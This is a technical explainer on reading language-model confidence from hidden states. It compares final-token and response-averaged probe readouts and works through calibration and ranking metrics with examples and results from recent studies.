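# Final-token versus averaged hidden states for reading out language model confidence

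## What a confidence probe reads and how it is judged

A confidence probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. It reads the model's internal states, which are numbers the model already computes as it writes, and turns them into a probability, such as 0.7, without changing the model. Developers can use that probability to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person for checking. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained such probes on question answering in six languages and described the added overhead as negligible, whereas some rival methods need extra queries or extra answers.

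The model produces an internal state, which is a vector, for each token (a short piece of text) at every layer. A 40-token answer therefore gives 40 vectors per layer, but an ordinary classifier takes a single vector as input. The readout is the rule for reducing the 40 vectors to one. A final-token readout uses the state at the last token of either the prompt or the response. An averaged readout uses the mean of the states over a specified set of tokens, normally those of the response.

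### From text to hidden states

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model wrongly answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the question and the answer have seven tokens each. Chat software also puts formatting markers around the question, and the last marker opens the model's turn.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, according to Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Every layer leaves one vector per token, and that vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Leaving out some notation, Kyriakou and colleagues' equation for one layer is

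new h_t = old h_t + g(old h_1, …, old h_t)

where h_t is the state at position t and g is the computation that the layer performs. The list inside the bracket stops at t. This restriction is causal attention: information moves between positions, but only from earlier ones to later ones. The state at "capital" in the answer can depend on the question and on "The capital". It cannot depend on "Sydney", and nothing that the model writes afterwards will alter it.

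The model writes one token at a time. The final-layer state at the last prompt token gives the probabilities for the first response token. The software picks a token, such as "The", adds it to the text, computes its states and picks the next token. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. A probe can take its input from any of these positions.

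| Position | In the example | What the hidden state can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | the marker that opens the model's turn | the question |
| A token inside the response | "Sydney" | the question and the answer up to "Sydney" |
| Last response token | the full stop | the question and the whole answer |
| End-of-sequence token | the marker after the full stop | the same, plus the fact that the answer has ended |

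Names for these positions vary between papers. Kyriakou and colleagues write "last query token" and "last answer token". Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, call the end of the prompt the "last context token". Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used the state at the colon that ended their prompts. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the last non-padding token of prompt plus answer (padding is filler that brings texts to equal length). This can be either the full stop or the end-of-sequence token, depending on whether the stored text includes that token. Generation software normally stops when the end-of-sequence token appears, so that token has no hidden state unless somebody runs the model one step further.

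Under causal attention, the state at the last prompt token cannot depend on the answer that follows. If the software samples answers at random, as it usually does, the model may answer the same question with "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, but this state is identical in both. A probe on it must therefore give both answers the same confidence, and can at best estimate how often the model gets the question right. The last response token comes after the answer but may carry little content of its own. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) notes that the last token of a sentence is generally punctuation. Any information about "Sydney" in the final token's state must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

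### The probe and its input

Write h_1, …, h_T for the hidden states of the T response tokens at one layer. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) gives the two basic readouts in this form:

final state: h_last = h_T

response mean: h_mean = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T

That work leaves the prompt tokens out of the mean, but other work sometimes includes them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) averages over all valid token positions of a text, and Stacey and colleagues tested separate means over the response, the prompt, and both. In the Sydney example, "mean pooling" could therefore mean averaging seven vectors or more than fourteen, so researchers who report an averaged readout need to specify which tokens they averaged. They also need to specify the kind of average, since Kyriakou and colleagues' probe also includes a learned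 weighted average, but across the layers at a single token.

The simplest probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the vector from the readout, w holds one weight for each dimension of h, and b is a constant. The sum z = w · h + b is the score, or logit, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

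### Labels and training

To find w and b, researchers need a few hundred or a few thousand answers, each graded for correctness. For short factual answers, a program can check for an exact match with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, is more lenient. AlignScore uses a trained model to grade factual consistency on a continuous scale, and a large language model can also grade the answers. Stacey and colleagues used all four methods in their evaluation, but mainly AlignScore.

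Each of these labels only approximates whether an answer is correct. Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models as judges and had two native speakers per language annotate 50 answers. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 90.3 per cent of the items on which both annotators agreed. In Japanese, though, it accepted only 62 per cent of the answers the annotators considered correct. A probe trained on such labels partly learns the judge's mistakes, and testing it on labels from the same judge will not reveal this.

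The source of the training answers also affects what a probe's probabilities mean. *LUMOS* pairs every question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own output where possible, so half the examples are correct by construction. A probe trained on them may separate correct from incorrect answers very well, but a probability of 0.5 reflects this even split rather than how often the model is right in use.

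With labels in hand, the researcher freezes the language model, runs the texts through it, stores the hidden states and looks for the w and b that minimise a loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* writes out the usual one, there for labels of grammaticality:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the N training examples, and y is 1 for a positive label and 0 otherwise. For a confidence probe, positive means correct. The first part penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The second part keeps the weights small, and the researcher tunes its strength α on separate data. This second part is needed because a linear probe with more weights than examples can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, trains probes on 444 programming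 tasks with vectors of 2,560 dimensions.

Most of the other precautions keep test data out of the training. *Code Correctness* computes the mean and scale of each dimension on the training portion alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection* groups its cross-validation by question, so that two answers to the same question are never split between training and test data, and *LUMOS* picks the layer on a development set. Another precaution is to compare the probe with a simple baseline. In *Code Correctness*, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC (a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance) of 0.657, so a probe on the raw hidden states could beat chance just by detecting prompt length. The paper therefore removes the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension, and its probe at the last prompt token still reached 0.881. Stacey and colleagues trained on 1,800 examples, while Ashok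 and May found that fewer than a thousand were often enough to predict what a model would go on to do.

When correct answers are rare, researchers often give them extra weight in the training loss, which raises the probabilities the probe produces. Kyriakou and colleagues set this weight in proportion to the imbalance. One of their models, Qwen3 8B, correctly answered 18 per cent of the French questions in MKQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, so each correct example counts about 4.6 times as much as a wrong one. Under this loss, an answer with a true 18 per cent chance of being right gets a stated probability of 0.5. The weighting preserves the order of the answers, but the stated probabilities no longer match how often the answers are right.

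### Averaging before or after the probe

A designer who wants to use all the response tokens can average the states and score the mean, or score each token and average the scores. For a linear probe the two routes give the same result:

w · h_mean + b = (1/T) Σ (w · h_t + b)

Applying a linear probe to the average hidden state gives the same score as applying it to each token and averaging the results, because multiplication distributes over addition. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which uses probes to flag risky conversations, describes a score based on the mean state and writes its formula as a mean of per-token scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe the same way. Every token therefore has equal weight in an averaged linear readout, and one can inspect each token's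 score separately.

The identity holds for scores before the sigmoid, but not for the probabilities after it. Suppose six tokens of the Sydney answer score +1 and "Sydney" itself scores −6. The mean score is 0, which gives a confidence of 0.50. If each score is converted to a probability first, six values of 0.73 and one of 0.002 average to 0.63. The results differ because one very low score can lower the mean score without limit, but one token can lower an average of seven probabilities by at most one seventh.

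The identity also fails for probes with more than one layer. Take two one-dimensional states, +2 and −2, and a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The mean state is 0, for which the unit returns 0. Applied to each state separately, the unit returns 2 and 0, whose mean is 1. The order of operations is therefore part of the method. Stacey and colleagues, whose main probe is a small neural network, average the states first. When the maximum is used instead of the mean, the order matters even for a linear probe. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest per-token score, while *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) pools the states before applying the weights.

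The identity holds for a fixed w, but training on final-token states will generally find a different w from training on means, so the identity does not justify training at one position and scoring at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions for several concepts at the last token of a text, then scored every token with them and took the maximum. Performance fell, and the paper concludes that a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to scoring every token.

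### Measuring the result

Ten invented answers are enough to show what the usual measures do. A probe has given them confidences between 0.15 and 0.95, and five of the ten are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers, two quantities for which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a work on monitoring deployed models, gives the formulas. The gaps then enter an average weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

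ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.95 right, 0.90 right, 0.85 wrong | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.070 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75 right, 0.70 right, 0.65 wrong | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45 right | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.35 wrong, 0.25 wrong | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
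| 0.0–0.2 | 0.15 wrong | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.21. With so few answers, this figure depends heavily on how the answers are binned. The same confidences give 0.10 with a single bin and 0.35 with ten (each bin including its lower edge). Larger test sets reduce this dependence but don't eliminate it.

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y. It requires no bins, and lower scores are better. Here it is 0.18.

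AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five wrong ones, those at 0.75 and 0.70 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.45 scores higher than three. The right answer therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

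The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, puts the order to use. Discard the answers one at a time, least confident first, and note the share of correct answers among those that remain. From ten answers down to one, this share averages 0.728. An oracle that discards every wrong answer before any right one would average 0.823, and random discarding 0.5. Stacey and colleagues, who use PRR as their main measure, define it as the probe's gain over random divided by the oracle's gain:

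PRR = (0.728 − 0.5) / (0.823 − 0.5) = 0.71

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is 1 for a perfect rejection order, 0 for a random one, and negative when the probe tends to reject the wrong answers last. Unlike AUROC in its usual form, PRR also works with graded correctness scores such as AlignScore.

Ranking answers well and giving correct probabilities are separate achievements, and it takes very little to pull them apart. Squeeze the ten confidences into the range from 0.9 to 1.0 without changing their order, or replace them all with 0.5:

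| Confidences | ECE (five bins) | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Squeezed into 0.9–1.0 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The squeezed scores rank answers exactly as well as before but are useless as probabilities. The constant has a perfect ECE even though it gives every answer the same score. Kyriakou and colleagues report a similar result on MKQA with Qwen3 8B, where a baseline that uses only the training accuracy had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.50, averaged over the six languages. Their probe on the last response token, trained and tested in French, had a worse ECE of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.82. They point out that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a measure on which a forecaster does best by stating its true probabilities. The Brier score is one, and the probe looks less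 impressive on it than on AUROC. Its Brier score was 0.14, only slightly better than the score of about 0.15 that a constant forecast of 0.18, the model's accuracy in French, would get. The extra weight on correct answers during training probably explains part of why the improvement is so small.

The right measure depends on how the probe is used. McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a classifier that uses more compute. They chose the median over a cut-off of 0.5 because their probes were imperfectly calibrated. Their system works as long as the scores are in roughly the right order. But if a medical assistant displays "90 per cent sure" beside its answers, about 90 per cent of those answers should be correct.

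## The case for the final token

Under causal attention, only the final token's state can depend on the whole text. In the Sydney example, the states at "The", "capital", "of", "Australia" and "is" would be the same if the model had gone on to write "Canberra". Only the states at "Sydney" and the full stop can differ. An average over the response therefore gives five sevenths of its weight to states that cannot reflect the mistake.

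Averaging dilutes the effect of a late mistake more as the answer gets longer. Suppose a mistake near the end lowers a linear probe's score at the last token by 4 and leaves the other scores unchanged. In a 40-token answer, the mean score falls by only 0.1. Larger probe weights can restore the size of the drop, but they also magnify unrelated differences between answers in the other 39 tokens, such as topic and wording. If the model goes wrong in its third word, though, nearly all the later states can reflect the mistake, so averaging loses little of the signal.

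Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026) claim in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* that the last token of a question and its answer represents "the model's committed answer state". Kyriakou and colleagues write more cautiously that the last response token "may encode" the model's confidence in the finished answer. They also treat the last prompt token as a stand-in for the entire input.

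The final-token readout is also simple, because researchers don't have to decide whether an average should include the prompt, the formatting markers or long reasoning. It needs the same amount of storage for a 400-token answer as for a four-token one.

P(True), an early confidence method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), uses the model's output. The model judges whether its own answer is true, and the probability of the word "true" serves as the confidence. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, credits them with showing that such a classifier can be more reliable than the model's stated confidence. Kyriakou and colleagues cite the same work to support using the last response token.

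Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced semantic entropy probes. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, and six of ten answers amount to "Canberra" and four to "Sydney", the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. If all ten agree, it is 0. A semantic entropy probe estimates the entropy from a hidden state, so the model doesn't need to generate several answers when the probe is in use. Training the probe requires no reference answers. But a model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0, so even a perfect semantic entropy probe would give this wrong answer full confidence.

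### Does the last state summarise the answer?

Causal attention shows what the last state can contain. It doesn't show that the state contains a judgement of whether the answer is right. Basic language model training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

which rewards each position for predicting the next token. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the next token is probably the end-of-sequence token, and the same is true after "Canberra." The loss at the full stop therefore puts little pressure on the model to work out which city is correct.

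Training also shapes a token's state indirectly, by how useful it is for later predictions, because later tokens attend to it. If false statements in the training text are often followed by corrections, a sign of error at the full stop would help predict the correction. But later tokens can attend to "Sydney" directly, so they don't need a summary at the full stop. Singh reports that Orgad and colleagues (2024) found truthfulness information concentrated in specific tokens, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that these come last.

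Results by layer suggest that next-token prediction does interfere with reading out confidence. The last layers turn the state into a prediction, and correctness is often harder to read there. In Yocam and colleagues' four models, the AUROC of last-token probes peaked about halfway through the layers and then declined. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five open models and found that calibration was typically best around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. Kyriakou and colleagues also found the most useful information in the middle layers. Advocates of the last token therefore rarely recommend reading it at the last layer.

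*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) provides a more direct test. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few trainable vectors into the input of a frozen model and trained them together with a linear probe, which still read a single position near the end of the answer. The added vectors raised AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both probes were close to chance. The vectors should have made little difference if the ordinary state at that position already held everything the model could work out about correctness, in a form that a linear probe can read.

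The trained vectors also improved how the model processed the question, before it had written anything. With them, a probe at the end of the prompt beat the plain probe at the end of the answer, again in eight of nine combinations, even though only the plain probe's state could depend on the answer. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since Mrykhin and Malykh searched over the number and placement of the vectors but kept the plain probe's regularization strength fixed. Even so, gains of around 0.1 in AUROC are hard to reconcile with the idea that the last state is a finished summary.

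The method lacks much of the simplicity that made the final token attractive. A plain probe trains on stored states, but training the vectors requires repeated passes through the whole language model. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training took about 27 hours.

### Four positions called "final"

"Final token" can refer to quite different positions in different papers. The table shows four, with the token the model has to predict at each.

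| Position | In the Sydney example | What usually comes next |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | the marker that opens the model's turn | the first word of the answer |
| Second-last token | "Sydney", or the full stop if the end-of-sequence token counts as the last | the full stop, or the end-of-sequence token |
| End of the answer | the full stop | the end-of-sequence token or another sentence |
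| End of a self-assessment request | the colon after "Confidence" in text added after the answer | a rating |

Mrykhin and Malykh use the second-last token as their position after the answer. In a short answer, this token can be the word that determines whether the answer is right. If that word names a city, for example, a probe there can read the city from the token's own state.

Three studies compare a state before the answer with one after it. Kyriakou and colleagues trained on French questions and tested on French and five other languages. Singh tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in English, Hindi and Hinglish, which mixes the two. Kale added a request for a confidence rating at both stages and read the last token of each request. The figures are AUROC:

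| Study and data | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kyriakou and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, MKQA, French | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Kyriakou and colleagues, same probes, mean of five other languages | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Singh, Llama 3.1, English | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Singh, Mistral, English | 0.755 | 0.894 |
| Singh, Qwen2.5, English | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| Kale, factual questions, mean of five models | 0.696 | 0.756 |
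| Kale, logic | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| Kale, mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 |

The state after the answer ranks answers better in every row. It also did so in all six of Singh's Hindi and Hinglish comparisons, where AUROC reached 0.99. Those results are less reliable than the English ones, which come from more balanced data. In Hindi, only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 answers counted as correct, so the estimate rests on very few positive examples. Singh also judged correctness by how much an answer overlapped with a single reference answer, so a correct answer worded differently could be marked wrong.

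Part of the gap in Kyriakou and colleagues' results could come from random sampling, because the prompt state is the same whichever answer the model samples. Sampling cannot explain the gap in Singh's or Kale's results, because their models always chose the most probable next token and the prompt therefore fully determined the answer. In principle, a good enough probe at the end of the prompt could have predicted that answer and whether it was correct. The remaining gap suggests that the model has not yet worked out enough of its answer at that point, or has not represented it in a form that a linear probe can read.

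Kale's main experiment shows that better training can close some of the gap. He first trained a probe on the states after the answer. He then trained a second probe, on the states before the answer, to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the correctness labels:

loss = Σ (ĉ_i − t_i)²

Here t_i is the first probe's probability for answer i and ĉ_i is the second probe's estimate. On factual questions the second probe reached an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for a probe trained directly on the labels. Both probes read the same state, so the improvement cannot come from extra information about the answer. A likely reason is that a probability such as 0.7 is a less noisy target than a right-or-wrong label. Kale also found that 25 examples were enough for the second probe to outperform direct training, but the first probe had used the full training set, so the method as a whole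 needs more than 25 labels.

Reading confidence at the end of the prompt has a practical advantage in any case. Kale estimates that reading it after the answer costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much. With the earlier reading, a system can, for instance, send hard questions to a stronger model without first generating a bad answer.

Better ranking sometimes came with worse calibration. On MKQA, across the five languages that Kyriakou and colleagues' probe had not trained on, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.13 at the end of the prompt and 0.20 at the end of the answer. On their other dataset, Global-MMLU, the averages were 0.21 and 0.29, although ECE for English and Spanish was lower at the end of the answer. Kyriakou and colleagues link changes in calibration to differences in the model's accuracy between languages, because a probe trained on languages where the model is right fairly often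 tends to be overconfident on languages where the model is right less often.

### Just before the answer

When a prompt has several parts, "the end of the prompt" can refer to more than one position. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four answer options. They took hidden states both at the last token of the question, before the options, and at the colon after "Answer", just before the model chose. They then used linear probes to predict two measures of the model's confidence, the calibrated probability of its chosen option and a verbal rating it gave in a separate pass.

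At the colon that ends the prompt, the best probe explained 58 per cent of the variance in the calibrated probability and 39 per cent in the verbal rating. At the last token of the question, both figures were close to zero in every layer, so a probe placed at the end of the question instead of the end of the prompt would have missed almost all of this signal.

The result is weaker evidence about open-ended questions. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on the options, which the model had not yet seen at the last question token. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" is easy if the alternatives are Paris, Lima and Oslo, and harder if they include Sydney. With open-ended questions there are no options, and Kyriakou and colleagues' probe reached 0.73 before the answer began.

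The 58 per cent also needs some care, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the final-layer state at that same colon, and one would expect a probe there to recover them fairly well. The verbal rating is more interesting because the model produced it separately, after seeing its answer. But both targets measure the model's confidence, and a state that predicts confidence quite well can still be a poor guide to whether the model is right. When Kumaran and colleagues used the states at the colon to predict correctness, AUROC was only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 that the calibrated probability achieved without a probe.

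### Asking for a self-assessment

Adding a request for a confidence rating is one way to deal with the mismatch between next-token prediction and correctness. If the text ends in "Confidence score (0-9):", predicting the next token means rating the answer. A good rating should depend on whether the answer is right, so encoding that information at the last position would help the model predict the rating.

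In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) use this position without training a probe. They take its hidden states from several of the last layers, convert each one into scores for the digits 0 to 9, average the scores across layers and turn them into probabilities. The confidence is the expected digit. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, the resulting confidences were much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.017 compared with 0.155 for the best of the four rival methods. They were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.615 compared with 0.606 for P(True).

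Kale's probes at the end of such a request improved ranking. After the answer, the best probes beat the model's verbal ratings by 0.10 in AUROC on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics, so the hidden state contained information that the ratings did not reflect. But Kale's main experiments do not compare the end of the request with the plain end of the answer, so they don't show how much the request contributed.

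*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers some evidence that a plain closing token can hold a summary too. The researchers disrupted the answer tokens in Gemma 3 27B, which disturbed the confidence the model then stated. They then restored the original state at a single position in a single layer. Restoring the state at the colon of the confidence request brought the stated confidence back almost completely, which is not very surprising because the model produces its rating from that position. Restoring the state at the newline straight after the answer brought back part of it. A newline has no content of its own, so its state must have carried information about the answer that the model later used.

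This is probably the best evidence that the model gathers its answer at the end. However, it supports only a summary of confidence, and the recovery was partial. According to the paper, retrieving a stored judgement may be one of several overlapping mechanisms.

### The last token against the mean

The comparisons so far set one token against another. Yocam and colleagues compared the last token with an average, and the last token won on all four of their models:

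| Model | AUROC, last token | AUROC, mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.888 | 0.648 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.905 | 0.798 | 0.11 |

Yocam and colleagues used 300 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 300 from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers. Each text had the form "Q: [question] A: [answer]". They call this whole text the prompt, which suggests that the probe was applied to answers from the datasets rather than answers the model had just written. They split the data into three equal parts, so each probe had about 200 training examples.

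What the mean covers makes a large difference here, and the paper never defines it. It calls the averages "sequence-averaged representations", which suggests that they include the question. If so, the comparison is much easier for the last token. With Q question tokens and T answer tokens, a linear probe on the full average gives

score = (Q · question mean + T · answer mean) / (Q + T) + b

where the two means are the average values of w · h over each part. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format has true and false answers to the same question. Under causal attention, the question states are identical for all of them, so the first term cannot help to separate a true answer from a false one. It does vary from question to question, which adds noise unless the probe learns to ignore it, and 200 examples are not many for learning that in a space of thousands of dimensions. An average over the answer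 alone would avoid this problem.

The choice of layer may also have favoured the last token. Yocam and colleagues picked the best layer by its AUROC on the evaluation data, which makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic. They list one best layer per model, and if they chose it using the last-token scores, the mean may have scored higher at another layer. The evaluation set had only 200 texts, half of them correct. At that size, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the 0.04 difference on LLaMA-3-8B could be partly chance. The gaps on the other three models are too large to be due to chance.

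The comparison is fairly good evidence against averaging over all tokens, at least for short texts with few training examples, but weak evidence against averaging over only the response. Short answers also favor the final token, because any mistake is close to the end. Kyriakou and colleagues limited their answers to 40 tokens, and they expect longer ones to need a more careful choice of position.

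## The case for averaging over the response

Averaging shrinks the effect of a single mistake, but it also shrinks variation between tokens that is unrelated to correctness. A probe's score at "Sydney" varies with the word itself, its place in the sentence and the model's prediction of the next word, because the hidden state reflects all of these. If some tokens score too high for such reasons and others too low, the errors partly cancel in the mean, while anything the tokens have in common remains.

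Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, saw this effect outside confidence estimation. They represented each sentence by the states of its last few tokens in DeepSeek-V3, and either averaged these states or joined them end to end. Compared with joining, averaging made sentences more similar to their paraphrases, which often have a different word order. It also made sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings less similar. The similarity of these pairs was above 0.7 in every layer with the joined states, but only above 0.4 with the mean. In informal tests with the last token alone, the patterns were similar but weaker.

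Averaging loses some information about order, because shuffling a set of vectors doesn't change their mean. But "Canberra, not Sydney" and "Sydney, not Canberra" still have different means, because attention makes each hidden state depend on the words before it.

Averaging also keeps evidence from the place where a mistake happens. Suppose a model writes a 100-word summary of a news report, and its only mistake is a wrong date in the second sentence. The hidden states at the date can reflect the conflict with the report. The final state can reflect it too, but only if attention carries the information forward, and next-token training does little to encourage that. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes on individual tokens and on whole responses, and found that hidden states contain evidence of text that the source doesn't support.

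The mean also depends less on how the response ends. One answer may stop at "Sydney" and another may add "Let me know if you have other questions." In the second case, the final-token readout takes its input from the end of a stock phrase. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models often state the answer in the first sentence, and reports AUROC gains from reading the end of that sentence instead of the last generated token. A length limit can also cut the answer off in the middle of a word, but in a 40-token mean that last fragment has a weight of only one fortieth. A long closing paragraph would still dilute the mean.

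### A model of signal and noise

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates when cancelling noise is worth the loss of signal.

Take a fixed linear probe and suppose that its score at each of T response tokens contains noise with standard deviation σ. The noise at any two tokens has correlation r. At k of the tokens, correct answers score higher than wrong ones by σ on average, and at the other T − k tokens there is no difference. The mean score then differs between correct and wrong answers by kσ/T. Its variance is the sum of T terms of σ² and T(T − 1) terms of rσ², divided by T²:

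variance of the mean = σ² (1 + (T − 1)r) / T

Dividing the difference by the square root of this variance gives the separation between the two classes, measured in standard deviations:

separation = (k/T) / √((1 + (T − 1)r) / T)

If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a separation of d gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

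With T = 40 and r = 0.1, the denominator is √(4.9/40) = 0.35, so averaging removes about two thirds of the noise. If the final-token readout uses an end-of-sequence token that lies outside the 40 and has a separation of 0.5, its AUROC is about 0.64.

| Tokens that carry the signal (k of 40) | Separation of the mean | AUROC of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
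| 40 | 2.86 | 0.98 |

The two readouts are equally good at k = 7. The final token is better when the mistake affects only a four-token name, but the mean is far better when it affects half the answer.

The correlation r matters because averaging cannot remove noise that all the tokens share. The topic of the question, for example, may raise or lower every score in the answer. The mean needs four tokens with signal to outperform the final token when r = 0, and fifteen when r = 0.5. Even if every token carries the signal, the separation cannot exceed 1/√r (about 3.2 for r = 0.1), however long the answer is.

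Longer answers don't change the break-even share much. For 400 tokens and r = 0.1, the mean needs signal in 64 tokens to break even, or 16 per cent of the response, compared with 17.5 per cent for 40 tokens. But a mistake that affects only four tokens out of 400 gives the mean a separation of 0.03, which is practically chance.

The model is a simplification, since real tokens differ in how much signal and noise they carry, and neighbouring tokens are probably more alike than distant ones. The probe is also fixed, whereas training would favour a direction with a clear correctness signal and little shared noise. The final token's separation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a higher value moves the break-even point a long way.

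### What published methods average

Several published methods average over tokens, but they don't all average hidden states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, do. They take the mean over the response tokens at every layer, which gives one vector per layer, h_0 to h_L. They then follow the path from the first vector to the last and score it without any trained probe or correctness labels:

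score = (1/L) Σ [ M(h_l, h_{l+1}) / M(h_0, h_L) − A(h_l, h_{l+1}) / A(h_0, h_L) ]

M is the distance between two vectors, and A is the angle between them. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have longer steps and smaller changes of angle, relative to the distance and angle between the two ends of the path, so a higher score indicates a correct answer. Averaging is only one step in this method, so we cannot tell from the overall results how much it contributes.

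Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, average a measure of attention instead. An attention head is one of the units that move information between tokens, and at each token it divides its attention over the text so far. If p_j is the share that goes to token j, their measure is

spread = 1 − Σ p_j²

The spread is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 0.9 when it is divided evenly over ten. The method averages the spread over the tokens of the question, the reasoning or the answer, and then over the heads. Without any training, this gave an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, compared with 0.597 for the mean hidden state, which was included as a baseline. This is weak evidence against averaged probes, because the baseline used final-layer states as a raw signal, with no classifier trained on them.

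Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, average the token probabilities and the entropy of the model's predictions separately over the prompt and the response. But they take their hidden states from the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, so their method is a final-token readout with some averaged features added.

The method in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) is further from a plain mean. It pushes each answer token's final-layer state in the direction that makes that token less likely and records how the model's predictions change. For open-ended answers, a small convolutional network with a pooling step combines these per-token measurements. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) treats the mean and maximum over all response tokens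 as one of five options, along with the first token, the last token, every token separately and sliding windows.

### Grounding Probes

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, compared an averaged readout with readouts from single tokens, and averaging did much better. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a model answers from them. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, has nearly 18,000 responses from six models. People marked every passage in these responses that the documents don't support, and a response counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one such passage.

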